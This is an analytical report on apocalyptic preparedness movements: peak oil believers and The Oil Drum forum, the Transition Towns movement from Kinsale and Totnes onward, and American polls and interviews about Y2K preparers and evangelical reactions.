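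Men made up 75 to 80 per cent of the respondents, and white people 89 to 91 per cent. Most were well educated and middle-aged. About 29 per cent called themselves liberal, 27 per cent very liberal and 7 per cent conservative, according to Energy Skeptic's *Review of Schneider-Mayerson "Peak Oil Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture"*. The journalist Kurt Cobb suggested that men outnumbered women because many peakists came from the oil industry. That may be true of the geologists who wrote about the peak, but it less obviously explains why most readers of a psychologist's blog were men.

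Many respondents described learning about peak oil as a shock, almost a revelation, that changed how they lived. The US invasion of Iraq in 2003, rising fuel prices and growing worry about the climate added to the effect. More than half of the respondents had never met another peakist in person. Friends and relatives called them "kooks" or "survival nuts", so many stopped raising the subject at home and at work. Kaminski reports that this made them eager to confide in a researcher.

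| What respondents had done to prepare | Share |
|---|---|
| Stockpiled goods | nearly 75% |
| Driven less | 53% |
| Bought a more fuel-efficient car | 32% |
| Changed occupation | 20% |
| Nothing | 11% |

Some of these steps are weak evidence of conviction. American petrol rose above $4 a gallon in the summer of 2008, and many people who had never heard of Hubbert drove less as a result. Changing occupation is stronger evidence. The most striking claim, that peakists left their partners over their beliefs, is based on 26 people, at most about 4 per cent of those who answered either survey. Half of the 26 had never met another peakist.

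Blog readers who volunteer for a survey are also a poor sample of the whole movement. Kunstler wrote about the collapse of the American way of life, and McMahon wrote for people frightened by that prospect. Their readers had probably changed their lives more than people who followed peak oil for the geology, and those who had made drastic changes had the most to report. The shares among all peakists are therefore likely to be lower than those in the table.

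Recruiting through blogs was still sensible. Even by Schneider-Mayerson's estimate of more than 200,000 American believers, fewer than one adult in a thousand was a peakist, so a random national sample of 1,000 people would have contained about one. But the surveys can only describe readers and can't measure how many there are, so they don't support that estimate.

### Private preparation and politics

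Although most of the respondents were left-leaning and feared an environmental disaster, they mostly stocked their cupboards rather than lobbying, marching or running for office. Schneider-Mayerson (2015), in *Peak Oil*, attributes this to a "libertarian shift" in American life. He argues that since the 1980s, Americans of every party had come to see themselves as individuals who look after their own affairs and expect little from the state. The internet strengthened this habit because people with an unusual fear could find one another, and get information and comfort, without meeting, so they had no local group to organise with. More than a third of the peakists he asked agreed that "most responses to peak oil are a form of survivalism".

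He also blames disaster films for making politics look pointless. In his sample, 78 per cent of peakists had seen *Independence Day* and 75 per cent *Mad Max*, and many admitted that such films had influenced how they pictured the future. But *Independence Day* was one of the biggest hits of the 1990s, so that 78 per cent means little without a comparison group.

Kaminski thinks peakists stayed out of politics for a simpler reason: they had looked at the evidence and concluded that it was too late for anyone to prevent the decline. They also expected national governments to cope badly with scarce oil and small local enterprises to do better.

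If fatalism kept peakists out of politics, those who still hoped for an orderly transition should have been more active than the doomers. If the cause was a general American retreat into private life, both groups should have been about equally inactive. Comparing peakists with other liberals of the same age and education would also help show whether they were unusually inactive, since most people do little in politics beyond voting.

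Some peakists denied that the movement was inactive. One of them, who writes Energy Skeptic, had belonged to the peak oil community since 2000. She or he admitted to only skimming the 301-page thesis, but listed political activity that it left out. San Francisco, Portland and Oakland set up peak oil task forces. John Hickenlooper, then mayor of Denver, gave a keynote at a peak oil conference in 2005. That year Roscoe Bartlett, a Republican congressman, founded a peak oil caucus in the House of Representatives with Tom Udall, a Democrat. Other activists worked in local food and cycling groups and avoided mentioning peak oil because it frightened people.

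These examples show that peakists could get officials to listen, but not that many ordinary members took part. The same author concedes that most people who came to a group in Oakland never returned, that the subject was too depressing to catch on, and that there was no solution, which was "why there is not a movement".

Members also objected to language that treated peak oil as a belief. The Energy Skeptic review compares "peakist" to "Darwinist", a word creationists use to make a scientific theory sound like a creed. In Resilience's *Apocalypse always* (2006), Cobb complained that people often asked him whether he believed in peak oil, as though evidence had nothing to do with it. He answered that he took it seriously because production had already peaked in oil wells, fields and whole countries.

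Cobb's answer defends the geology well, but Schneider-Mayerson was studying people who expected industrial society to collapse, and the decline of an oil field is not evidence that it will. Cobb also granted that peakists shared an "obsession with dates" with past apocalyptic cults. Kaminski did not object to the religious comparison and called *The Long Emergency* a bible for many readers, including himself.

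### What other Americans thought

Worry about expensive oil was far more common than peakism. In Resilience's *Peak oil perceptions* (2011), the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet describes a survey of 1,001 American adults that he and two colleagues ran between 24 December 2009 and 3 January 2010. The sample was meant to be representative of all American adults, and came from an online panel that a polling firm had recruited by dialling random telephone numbers.

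Because news organisations had paid little attention to peak oil, the researchers asked about oil prices instead. They told respondents that some energy experts expected prices to rise dramatically, "possibly tripling in price within five years", and asked how likely that was. Twenty-four per cent said very likely and 52 per cent somewhat likely, though mentioning experts probably encouraged people to agree. About 65 per cent thought a tripling would be very harmful to the economy, and 44 per cent thought it would be very harmful to Americans' health. Oil then cost about $80 a barrel, and its price never came close to tripling over the next five years.

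The people most worried about an oil price shock were unlike those who answered Schneider-Mayerson's surveys. Strong conservatives were over 20 percentage points more likely than strong liberals to expect severe economic harm. Among people who dismissed climate change, 75 per cent expected such harm, almost 20 points more than among those most alarmed about the climate. Fear of a price shock was therefore common on the right, but few conservatives seem to have gone on to read Kunstler or McMahon. Peakists went further than most people by predicting that scarce oil would bring down industrial society, though Nisbet and his colleagues acknowledged that their questions did not measure whether the public accepted that prediction.

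### The Oil Drum

Kyle Saunders of Colorado State University and Dave Summers, a professor of mining engineering in Missouri, founded The Oil Drum in April 2005 and wrote under the names Prof. Goose and Heading Out. Readership jumped whenever an energy disaster was in the news. Hurricane Rita produced the first thread of more than 200 comments that September, and the site drew over 75,000 unique visits a day during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. In their farewell, reprinted in EHS Manager's *The Last Post of The Oil Drum (TOD) an internet energy phenomenon* (2013), the editors counted more than 7,500 articles and 960,000 comments, or over 300 comments a day for eight years.

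Volunteers wrote the articles, many of which analysed production figures or extraction technology. Most of them had professional reputations to lose by being wrong in public. The writers included a petroleum geologist who had spent 20 years at Amoco, an investment banker, a farm manager and a former US Air Force intelligence officer. Another, the insurance actuary Gail Tverberg, retired early in 2007 to work on the limits of oil supply.

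The other half of the site was Drumbeat, a digest of energy news with an open discussion underneath. Its editor, Leanan, never revealed their real name. According to the farewell, Drumbeat and the quantitative articles often pulled readers in opposite directions. Some came for the charts, while one regular wrote that "the comments were the site" and that he opened a story only if it had comments.

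At the start, Saunders invited sceptics to prove the site wrong and asked only that they bring "evidence and reason". Commenters were expected to know the data and often posted their own charts and links. These rules kept discussion well above the usual internet standard, but they favoured questions that could be answered with numbers over harder ones to quantify, such as how society would change after the peak. One reader later complained that the site had narrowed to production data just when social change had become the interesting question.

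The writers disagreed about what would follow the peak. One Australian contributor said he might be the only person in the peak oil world who saw it as a great opportunity to switch to clean energy rather than the trigger for the end of industrial civilisation. He was exaggerating, but his remark suggests how gloomy the others were. The commenters included doomers who expected mass death and engineers who thought the problem was mainly political.

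*Peak Oil and the Everyday Complexity of Human Progress Narratives* (Pruit, 2012) compared comments on The Oil Drum with those on Peak Oil Debunked, a rival blog whose main writer, JD, considered the peak "a serious but manageable technical problem". Pruit read six months of posts published between 2005 and 2009, including the summer of 2008, when oil reached $147 a barrel. He classified the stories in them by how close the tellers thought the problem was and how much faith they had that anyone could solve it.

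Pruit found five types of story. Cornucopians denied there was a real problem. "Technological accommodationists" expected new technology to arrive before oil ran short. In "timely saviour" stories, society temporarily overshoots its limits, then recovers through hard work and planning. Doomers thought trouble was near and had little faith in any remedy, and "die-off" stories were bleaker still. The timely saviour story appeared on both sites, but most of the examples came from Peak Oil Debunked.

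The types describe stories, so the same person can fit different types at different times. Pruit uses JD as an example of a cornucopian in August 2005, when he accused doomers of wanting to exterminate much of humanity, and of an accommodationist in July 2008, when he expected civilisation to "muddle through". Another commenter, Ari, told a cornucopian story in 2008 and a timely saviour story in 2009. A one-time survey question about optimism would not have recorded either change.

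Commenters on each site also made the other sound more extreme than it was. At Peak Oil Debunked, Ari accused the Oil Drum crowd of "sitting around" and talking about living off the grid while others worked to keep it running. Yet a pessimist on The Oil Drum wrote that people could in theory still respond in time but so far had not. Pruit's examples show the range of opinion well, but not how many readers held each view.

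Most readers never posted, which is a problem for anyone studying a forum archive. Some who had left little or no trace there came forward only when the site was about to close. One had written four comments in almost four years, and others were posting for the first time. A long-time reader had left an ordinary life for a community that used no fossil fuels, cut personal carbon emissions from 10 tonnes to 1, and campaigned on oil and climate. Another had used knowledge from the site about shale and oil prices to get a senior job in the industry, and now helped to produce oil and gas. A third had used the information in local politics.

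### A doomer's way in and out

Newcomers searching the web for information about oil could easily find Life After the Oil Crash, a much darker site run by Matt Savinar. Bartlett quoted it at length in speeches to Congress. The site's most detailed critic among the sources here is a former reader who published *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) on Peak Oil Debunked under the name Doctor Doom.

Doctor Doom had worried about oil since his childhood in the 1970s, when experts seemed to say it would last 30 years. By the mid-1990s the reserve figures had grown and the price had crashed, so the danger seemed to have receded. About ten years later he argued over dinner with an environmentalist friend who thought renewable energy could meet all energy needs. He went online to prove her wrong and found Savinar's site, which he said "knocked me out of my chair".

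Doctor Doom had assumed that oil would flow at full rate until it was nearly gone. Savinar argued that output would start to fall much earlier, and that by then it would be too late to switch, because building a new energy system takes energy. He dismissed the alternatives to oil one at a time. He also argued that modern farming depended on fossil fuels, so billions of people would die of hunger or in wars over what was left. Doctor Doom fell into "a black despair". Other readers of his essay recognised the experience. One had felt so ill after reading a similar site that he switched off the computer. He then bought *The Long Emergency*, which made him feel worse.

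Doctor Doom warned his friends and family, joined an online discussion group, bought a small motorbike and changed his light bulbs. He also kept working on his friend's question, and learned that solar panels covering about a seventh of Nevada could supply all of America's electricity. Wind turbines had become competitive, and within a few years a solar panel now generated as much energy as was used to make it. He began to notice mistakes in the argument that had frightened him.

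He wrote that doomers treated any drop in energy use as a catastrophe, although Europeans used about half as much oil per person as Americans. They assumed that jobs done with oil could not be done any other way, although many mines and factories already ran on electricity. They counted the energy needed to build efficient cars as an extra burden, though factories were building millions of cars every year anyway. They rejected each alternative because it could not replace oil by itself, without considering what several could do together.

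The third point is the strongest, because it removes much of the supposed barrier to switching. It applies less well to power stations and railways, which a country would have to build on top of its usual production unless it gave up building something else. Doctor Doom answered that the country could stop building roads, airports and shopping malls.

He left as much because of the doomers' "smug" certainty as because of their errors. He compared the movement to a doomsday cult and suspected that some members welcomed collapse because they hoped to lead the farming society that followed. He no longer expected collapse, but he still thought oil production was at or near its peak.

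His story is one anonymous account on a blog set up to attack doomers, so it can't show how most people left. Some of the comments below it describe a forum that edited posts and expelled dissenters, although one of the expelled admitted making a personal attack. Another man had left after about six months of posting, put off by the bickering that followed the London bombings of July 2005. He recalled that when the Buncefield oil depot in England exploded that December, some members announced that it would finish the country.

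### Why The Oil Drum closed

On 3 July 2013, Rembrandt (2013) announced in *An End to Eight Years of The Oil Drum* that the board had voted unanimously to turn the site into an archive. He explained that too few people were contributing good articles and that the site was expensive to run.

Readers immediately offered money, articles and free servers. Leanan replied that money was not the main issue. The site had once carried advertising but gave it up when it became a non-profit organisation. About two years earlier, the staff had cut Drumbeat from daily to four times a week because the alternative was to close. They would not hand the site over because a new owner might let it lapse or fill it with oil company propaganda. They also could not agree on what kind of owner to look for. The organisers had chosen staff for their differing opinions, and Leanan asked whether the right successor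 would be a doomer or a cornucopian, for nuclear power or against it.

Several would-be contributors disputed that the site was short of articles. A former editor said it had turned down her pieces because they were controversial, and two readers said the editors had rejected or ignored theirs. If they were right, the high standards that had earned the site its reputation also left it with fewer articles to publish.

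It is harder to tell whether shale oil caused the site to close. US oil output had been growing for several years by then, and one reader complained that the press now expected the country to become a net exporter. Another thought the closure looked like a surrender to ExxonMobil and to Leonardo Maugeri, a former oil executive who had forecast plentiful supply. A site about oil scarcity must have found it harder to attract readers and writers as the shale boom filled the news.

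The timing of The Oil Drum's closure fits the shale explanation only loosely. According to a reader who checked Google's figures, searches for the site had been low and steady for years, with a small peak around June 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon spill. American crude also climbed back above $100 a barrel on the day the closure was announced, so oil was still expensive. Shale probably made tired volunteers less willing to continue, but their fatigue and their disagreements about what to do next are better documented. One reader offered a simpler reason, which was that oil supply changes over five or ten years, while people who visit a website every day want news.

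Some of the audience moved to Peak Oil Barrel, a site run by the Oil Drum regular Ron Patterson. Energy Bulletin, the movement's other main website, had become Resilience.org under the Post Carbon Institute. Greer thought it had replaced detailed work on energy with vague enthusiasm about green causes.

Schneider-Mayerson surveyed peak oil believers again after the shale boom began, probably with the July 2013 questionnaire that appears in his book. Bello reports that only 10 per cent had come to question their beliefs, while the rest had largely shifted their fears to climate change. The true share of doubters was probably higher, because people who have lost interest in a forecast are less likely to answer questions about it. Even so, many readers could leave a peak oil website and still expect a catastrophe.

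## Field studies of collapse preparation and Transition Towns

Schneider-Mayerson surveyed peakists and counted those who had stockpiled goods or changed occupation. Letters, blogs and advice columns show how these people and their families experienced such choices. Others who accepted the same oil forecast tried to prepare whole towns instead, and their groups became the Transition movement.

### Preparing a household

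*Imagining Life Without Oil, and Being Ready* (Leland, 2010) describes Jennifer Wilkerson, a 33-year-old moderate Democrat from Virginia who designed computer interfaces. One Saturday in 2010, during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, she spent three hours on a telephone course about life after petroleum. She worried about food shortages, economic collapse and a breakdown of civil order.

Peakists who went further often wanted land. According to Hemenway, Heinberg and others expected a future with far fewer people, many of them living in the country and growing most of their own food. Some argued that only those who could tan hides and shape flint would survive. Sharon Astyk, a writer who taught a class called Adapting in Place, lived on 27 acres with her husband, an astrophysics professor, and their four children. Her more modest advice to readers included drying food, chopping wood and planting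 a window box wherever they already lived.

These steps carried very different risks if the forecast was wrong. A family could still eat its stored food and the vegetables it grew, but someone who left a career might not get it back. One peakist wrote to the psychologist Kathy McMahon about quitting work and withdrawing from old friends after deciding "not to go down with the ship".

### Strains at work and at home

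In early 2006, McMahon began inviting readers to describe their reactions to peak oil. In Resilience's *Stages of peak oil awareness* (2010), she describes a common sequence. People started with disbelief, then read obsessively in search of a solution that everyone else had missed. Engineers often found this stage hardest, because they were used to problems with answers. Numbness followed, then quarrels or silence when people tried to tell others.

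Some of the letters describe serious harm. An academic with two children and a tenure-track job struggled to do other research. A man who hid his sorrow with drink and drugs for at least seven years lost his partner. A 26-year-old wheelchair user who depended on medical products made from oil could not see himself surviving and drank heavily. Another correspondent stopped reading, talking or thinking about peak oil for six weeks and was glad of the break.

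The letters show what kinds of harm occurred but not how common they were, since people who coped well had less reason to write to a psychologist. Oil was not always the only cause, as one writer already had severe anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. McMahon regarded peak oil as a fact and jokingly diagnosed optimists with "Panglossian Disorder", so she was inclined to see fear as a reasonable response. But she also told readers who felt certain they had no future that they might have treatable depression.

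Couples fell out when one partner wanted to prepare and the other did not. Astyk received emails about this almost constantly and knew several marriages that had ended over it. She conceded that it "really does sound crazy" when a spouse, after dozens of hours of reading, announces that the family must buy a farm and goats, stockpile food and stop going to films. In Powering Down (2009), a husband who had broken the news to his own wife advised others not to be too gloomy. McMahon was about to publish a guide for couples who disagreed, according to Resilience's *Peak Moment 199* (2011). The amount of advice suggests that the problem was familiar, although Schneider-Mayerson found few peakists who had left their partners.

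The effect on savings is harder to establish, because people who wrote for advice mostly described their fears and quarrels, not their bank balances.

Astyk's remedy was to stop arguing about the forecast. She won over her thrifty husband by pointing out what each change would save, and suggested that others mention better food or time together. Her friend Robert Waldrop talked about good food, good health, local farmers and saving money, and almost never about peak oil.

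### Kinsale's plan and the spread of Transition

Rob Hopkins taught permaculture, a way of designing farms and settlements on ecological principles, at a college in Kinsale, an Irish harbour town of about 7,000 people. After watching *The End of Suburbia*, a documentary about peak oil, he and his students worked out a plan for the town to use less oil after production peaked, according to Our World's *The World's Next Breath*. He calls the method "Energy Descent Action Planning" in *Kinsale Energy Descent Action Plan (2005)*, a page on his blog, Transition Culture.

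An energy descent plan sets out how a town can cut its energy use before shortages force it to. According to Transition Towns NZ's *What are Transition Towns?*, Kinsale's plan covered energy, farming, health, education and the local economy. Louise Rooney, one of the students, developed the idea of a Transition Town and presented it to the town council, which adopted the plan.

For *Rewilding, solar panels and zero waste...an eco revolution reshaping a Cork town*, O'Mahony (2026) visited the Kinsale group as it turned 21. The group had installed 16 solar panels at the college and others at a community centre, and a local school was next. Its chairman, Donal Chambers, was trying to get 20 to 30 households to buy panels in bulk. Volunteers planted trees and meadows and met monthly to share skills. More than 150 people came to the birthday festival, but the group had only about ten core members,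 and Chambers wanted a paid administrator.

This work is useful, but it falls far short of ending the town's use of fossil fuel. Sixteen ordinary solar panels generate about as much electricity in a year as one or two Irish homes use. Chambers blamed the government's lack of ambition, and he had a point, since ten volunteers can't rebuild a town's energy supply. To find out whether the plan made a difference, a researcher would have to compare Kinsale's energy use since 2005 with that of similar towns that had no plan.

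Hopkins moved to England and in 2006 worked with a group in Totnes, a small town in Devon. His later book, *The Transition Handbook*, sets out twelve steps for starting a group. A few organisers form a steering group and agree in advance that others will replace it. They show films, hold talks and approach existing local groups, then launch the project at a public event called the Great Unleashing. Working groups on subjects such as food and energy then take over. They start visible projects, teach practical skills, get to know the council and ask older residents how they lived with less oil. The last step is the energy descent plan.

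Having a set of steps to follow helped the Transition Towns idea spread. Britain had more than 400 Transition groups by 2011, according to UKERC's *Transition Towns movement*. The groups set up community energy companies and local currencies, and arranged for residents to support nearby farms.

The best-known currency was the Totnes Pound. Residents exchanged sterling for notes that only local businesses accepted, which was meant to keep money in the town for longer. However, shopkeepers still needed sterling to buy anything that nobody nearby produced.

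### Fear and political conflict

Hopkins thought environmentalists had too often given people distressing information and expected them to change. In Transition Culture's *The Rocky Road to a Real Transition* (2008), he argued that groups should let people talk about their feelings about peak oil and climate change. The Totnes group held an evening on whether to fly, using a "fishbowl", in which a few people talk in the middle of the room while the others listen. Participants discussed what they would miss if they gave up flying, and nobody had to defend a position.

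Many peakists felt alone with what they knew, and Transition groups gave them company and something to do. This may well have made their fear easier to live with, but an anecdote about one good evening can't show that members were less afraid than peakists who read forums at home.

The same gentleness drew criticism from the left. Hopkins's essay was a reply to a booklet by Paul Chatterton and Alice Cutler of the Trapese Collective, a group of activist educators. According to Dickinson College, they supported the movement but thought it avoided the people with power. In the passages Hopkins quotes, they wrote that campaigners must "identify and name the enemies" and take on vested interests in the media, government and business. They also feared that councils would use Transition groups to look green, and questioned a model that relied on a few experts, mostly well-educated white men.

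Hopkins agreed about the experts and said the network was passing decisions down to regional and local groups. He did not change his position on conflict, because he wanted Transition to appeal to the Rotary Club and the Women's Institute as much as to radicals, and thought that blaming people would drive them off. Some evidence supports him. One man who commented on the essay had joined the Brighton group because it was apolitical. Hopkins also described a regional development official who, after a question from the audience, promised to have his economists study future oil prices. A promise at a public meeting is weak evidence of influence, though a protest might not have secured one.

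His other argument depended on the oil forecast. He wrote that local economies would replace global ones whether or not anyone campaigned for them, because global trade would become unfeasible without cheap oil. He found it hard to see how politicians could stand for election in ten years' time without being honest about falling energy use. Oil cost more than $120 a barrel when he wrote this. Ten years later, US oil output had passed its 1970 record and politicians were still promising growth. Chatterton and Cutler therefore had the stronger case on this point, because if scarcity will not force governments and companies to change, somebody has to persuade or defeat them.

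In a related complaint in 2009, Alex Steffen, an American writer on sustainability, mocked people for "looking into the face of apocalypse... and deciding to start a seed exchange", as quoted in GOOD's *The Transition Town Debate*. He thought they should found a real credit union or rewrite banking rules instead of printing a local currency. Hopkins answered in Resilience's *Responding to Alex Steffen’s Critique of Transition at WorldChanging* (2009) that Steffen had misdescribed Transition and then proposed replacing it with what it had been all along. The community energy companies partly support Hopkins, because they own equipment and sell power. But Steffen was right that local projects don't change banking law, which was always beyond a town group's power.

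Some groups now take up political causes. In 2026, Transition Town Worthing's *National Emergency Briefing Film* asked supporters to sign a parliamentary petition and email their MPs, and the Kinsale group made a formal submission about a planned mussel farm in the harbour.

### From oil to climate and community

Transition's emphasis shifted gradually from peak oil to climate change. Hopkins was already pairing the two in 2008, so groups could put more weight on the climate as oil became plentiful. The movement's international charity still lists peak oil among its legal objects, alongside resource scarcity and economic resilience. Yet Transition Together's *Our Future*, which introduces the movement to newcomers in Britain, covers climate, inequality, division and discrimination but does not mention oil.

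Hopkins has changed his argument too. In 2008 he expected expensive oil to make towns more local whether people liked it or not. In *No More Dystopian Stories*, a June 2026 podcast interview with Hagens, he suggested that people's inability to picture a better future may be the deepest barrier to building one. If oil won't force the change, people have to want it, which may be why he now writes about imagination.

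The charity's recent newsletters show how far its work has moved from preparing for disaster. Transition Network's *November 2026* (2026), published during a major oil shock, opened with an appeal for money to help people attend a gathering in Portugal. It also advertised a 16-week course on economic democracy and a "Cultural Transformation" game. Some disaster preparation remains, since the same issue announced a talk on how to stay in touch if communication systems fail.

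The Transition movement has shrunk. Chambers recalls more than 1,300 groups worldwide at its height. Transition Network's *Trustees’ Report and Financial Statements* lists just over 950 in 69 countries in the year to March 2025. Britain had over 250 by the latest count, down from more than 400 across the UK in 2011. The charity also has only 16 national and regional hubs, fewer than in recent years, although its trustees hope that a smaller, more committed set will work together better.

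Counts of Transition groups are rough because entries on Transition Network's online map can be out of date. The entry *Kinsale*, for the oldest group in the movement, had gone 1,190 days without an update, so a reader might have thought the group was no longer active. Other entries may list groups that stopped meeting years ago.

The movement's central staff have had trouble with funding. In 2021 Britain's National Lottery Community Fund awarded £5,977,444 for ten years of work in Britain, according to Transition Network's *Transition Together in Britain*. The Fund then closed the grant programme and, at a review after three years, did not renew the money. McCartney (2024) told the groups in *Full Statement on Transition Funding* that the Fund had also rejected a new bid at the first stage. The trustees expected most of the British project to end in December 2025. In the year to March 2025,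 lottery money and an anonymous foundation had supplied nearly 99 per cent of the charity's income of about £1 million.

### Why some groups lasted

In a 2013 comment reposted by Westenra (2013), the peak oil writer Mike Ruppert predicted that Transition groups would "atrophy and fade" and said that many former members had dropped the name. The Oil Drum announced its closure that year, but hundreds of Transition groups still meet.

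One likely reason is that much of what the groups did was worth doing even if oil stayed plentiful. Solar panels cut bills, orchards grow fruit and monthly skill-shares bring neighbours together. In The Ecologist's *Hope as a radical act*, a reviewer who grew up in Totnes credits Transition with community orchards, climate book groups and energy-saving schemes there. The Oil Drum's analysis of oil supply had few such benefits.

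But useful projects can't fully explain why some groups lasted. Transition Together says that thousands of groups have started since 2005, so most have presumably ended or changed into something else, even though they offered similar benefits. Concern about the climate also gave members a new reason to stay. Grants kept the central charity running, but they don't explain Kinsale, which is outside the British programme. The Kinsale group also benefited from the college, where Chambers took over the permaculture course in 2015 before becoming chairman.

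Nobody has a good record of why groups stopped. Transition Network's *October 2026* (2026) describes someone who co-founded a group in 2010, developed it for four years and then watched it turn into something else. This person missed the movement but did not know how to rejoin, and the charity has since asked other former members to get in touch. An earlier questionnaire, which collected members' stories in eight languages, drew so few replies at first that staff shortened it and started again. A group disappears from the map whether its members fell out or it became a food co-operative, which is arguably a success.

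Kinsale and Totnes are especially unrepresentative of Transition Towns. Hopkins worked in both, journalists visit them, and both still have groups. To find out whether practical projects helped groups survive, a researcher would have to start with a list of groups from about 2010, including those that soon disbanded, and compare those that built something with those that mostly held talks.

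## Polls and interviews on Y2K preparers

Transition groups could find new reasons to meet when oil became plentiful, but Y2K preparers were all getting ready for the same night. Pollsters questioned Americans about Y2K until three days before it. The polls show what ordinary people planned to do, but include little about the few who expected society to collapse. Reporters' interviews and a handful of academic studies are better sources on those people.

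### What Americans expected

Between December 1998 and December 1999, Gallup (1999) surveyed American adults five times for USA Today and the National Science Foundation.

| Percentage of adults who | Dec 1998 | Mar 1999 | Aug 1999 | Nov 1999 | Dec 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| had heard a great deal about Y2K | 39 | 56 | 64 | 70 | 67 |
| expected major problems | 34 | 21 | 11 | 12 | 7 |
| expected major problems for themselves | 14 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
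| would stockpile food and water | 26 | 39 | 36 | 40 | 42 |
| would withdraw a large amount of cash | 31 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 21 |
| would buy a generator or wood stove | 17 | 24 | 14 | 13 | 12 |

The last three rows include people who had already taken the step.

As Americans heard more about Y2K, they worried less and fewer planned to withdraw cash, but more planned to store food and water. Some of those who planned to stock up were probably preparing for their neighbours' panic. *Poll Finds Chicago Residents Anxious About Y2K Woes* (Los Angeles Times, 1999) described a survey of 515 people in the Chicago area, 40 per cent of whom wanted to stock bottled water. Many respondents expected no computer problems but wanted to be ready in case others emptied the supermarkets.

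The stockpiling figures also depend on how Gallup asked the question. In December 1999 it read a list of precautions to half the sample, which produced the 42 per cent figure. When it asked the other half to describe their plans in their own words, only 20 per cent mentioned food, slightly fewer than in March, and 51 per cent planned nothing.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of trouble. In mid-December, 7 per cent said the bug would cause major problems. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* reports that nine days later, 37 per cent thought major problems were at least somewhat likely. Opinion probably had not changed that much. The later question let people choose a degree of likelihood, and only 7 per cent chose "very likely".

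Far fewer Americans later remembered preparing for Y2K than had planned to. In a later YouGov poll, only 7 per cent remembered stockpiling supplies and 9 per cent withdrawing cash. People forget small purchases, and some respondents may have been children in 1999, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that many households that planned to stockpile bought only a few extra tins, or nothing.

The share of Gallup's respondents who forecast a total economic breakdown or catastrophe fell from 4 per cent to 1 per cent over the year. One per cent of the last sample was about ten people, too few to support conclusions about the religion, jobs or politics of people who expected a collapse.

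### Programmers, survivalists and millennial Christians

The people who expected a collapse came mainly from three overlapping groups. One was programmers, who had seen the faults for themselves. In July 1998 Ed Yourdon announced that he was leaving New York because he thought it would "resemble Beirut" within days of the new year, according to the Dallas Observer's *Bugged By the Millennium*. Brown (1998), in *Millennium bugging out*, interviewed Cory Hamasaki, a programmer repairing systems for several clients. Hamasaki was stockpiling goods at his home in the city and helping a friend turn a farm into a retreat in case things got worse.

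Hamasaki claimed that 90 per cent of experts with more than 20 years' experience of large systems expected something bad to happen, though he cited no survey. He was certain that systems would fail but admitted he did not know what would follow. He said that civilisation might collapse or people might build a better world. His experience qualified him to predict that programs would break, but it was much less help in predicting riots, which depend on how people respond.

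Survivalists had been trading advice on misc.survivalism, a public online discussion group, for years before Y2K brought in new members. Brown found programmers and gun enthusiasts there debating how to purify water, which sidearm to carry and whether dog meat was edible. Paul Milne, a former commodities broker, had moved to a 10-acre farm in Virginia, where his family was raising livestock and storing food and guns. He argued that he would still be alive if he was wrong, whereas the optimists would be dead if they were.

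Milne's argument works well for cheap precautions, because even a small chance of empty shops can justify a cupboard of food, but it works badly for giving up a career or a home, which the family loses whether or not the disaster comes. Tim May, a technology industry veteran, applied the same reasoning more carefully. He did not know how likely a disaster was, but thought it reasonable to spend $5,000 or $10,000 on supplies and generators and stay in his house.

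Millennial Christians fitted Y2K into their beliefs about the return of Christ. Many evangelicals are premillennialists, who expect wars and disasters before he comes, so a worldwide computer failure could look like a sign. Gary North, whose theology was different, thought it part of his duty to bring America down, according to Time, so that a Bible-based state could replace it, one that would execute blasphemers, heretics and adulterers. He therefore had a reason to want his forecast to come true. That does not make the forecast wrong, but it may help to explain why he was still insisting in late 1998, despite news of repairs, that the fault could not be fixed.

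Others besides North's followers shared this hope. J.D. Belanger admitted in Countryside, a magazine popular with survivalists, that his greatest fear was that Y2K would be a dud.

Each group supplied something the others lacked. Few religious forecasters had any authority on computers, so they needed the programmers'. North's doctorate was in history, and Steve Farrar, another Christian author, wrote that he had no expertise in computers. The programmers knew little about wells or livestock and learned from the survivalists, who gained a date and a technical explanation for a breakdown they had long expected. North's website was useful to all of them. Its message board for people who wanted to relocate drew hundreds of messages a day.

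The groups also shared language. Candace Turner, who sold insulated shelters called Survival Domes from her farm in Missouri, described learning about the bug as being "Y2K born". Members of her mailing list were planning "covenant communities".

The mixture embarrassed some of the technical people. Robert Smith, a systems administrator in Los Angeles who planned to spend the new year in a small Irish town, told Brown that anyone who admitted to being worried risked being taken for a militiaman or a bomber. Some preparers also took only the advice they liked. Thomas Clark, a self-described fundamentalist in Chicago who was preparing to leave for the wilderness, credited Peter de Jager's articles with persuading him. But de Jager opposed running away, because he feared that if enough people fled, nobody would be left to keep industry working, and the survivalists would cause the breakdown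 they had predicted.

### Evangelical believers and critics

Evangelicals responded to Y2K in different ways. McMinn (2001), in *Y2K, The Apocalypse, and Evangelical Christianity*, identified five Protestant interpretations of it, each linking a view of the end times to particular behaviour, and three strategies that churches adopted. Tapia (2002), in *Techno-Armageddon*, studied one small subculture of millennial Christians, analysing its periodicals from 1999 and interviewing members that summer and again in January 2000. Members drew on traditional doctrine, modern American versions of it and the ways Christians nationally were interpreting Y2K. Because Tapia also interviewed them before the date, she did not have to rely on their later memories of what they had believed.

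Even the best-known alarmists could be more moderate in their own preparations than in their preaching. Jerry Falwell preached about divine judgement, and his church sold a set of video sermons on Y2K for $28. But he told Christianity Today that he would prepare his family as if a natural disaster had been forecast, with water, canned goods and perhaps a generator.

Others treated the bug as a chance to serve. Shaunti Feldhahn founded the Joseph Project 2000 in Georgia to help congregations dig a well for emergencies or check whether utilities were ready. James Dobson, who hosted a popular Christian radio programme, looked for a middle ground between panic and doing nothing.

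Several denominations opposed the alarm. The Assemblies of God told its members not to hoard food, withdraw their money or expect Western civilisation to collapse. Jim Jacobson, who ran a Christian relief group, pointed out that Americans were hoarding for a hypothetical disaster while many Christians in poor countries already lived without electricity or running water. Charisma, a magazine for charismatic Christians, ran a cover showing a terrified family in a basement full of food under the headline "Doomsday Madness", and its editor dismissed the warnings as nonsense, according to Religion News Service.

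The alarm disrupted churches and ministries. Tim Chambers, a pastor in Joplin, Missouri, said it had strained some relationships in his congregation of 250. InterVarsity Christian Fellowship postponed its large missions conference from December 1999 to December 2000 because of worries about safety and travel. Steve Hewitt, the editor of Christian Computing magazine, who persistently urged calm, told Christianity Today that ministries around the country had cancelled New Year's Eve events because they were scared.

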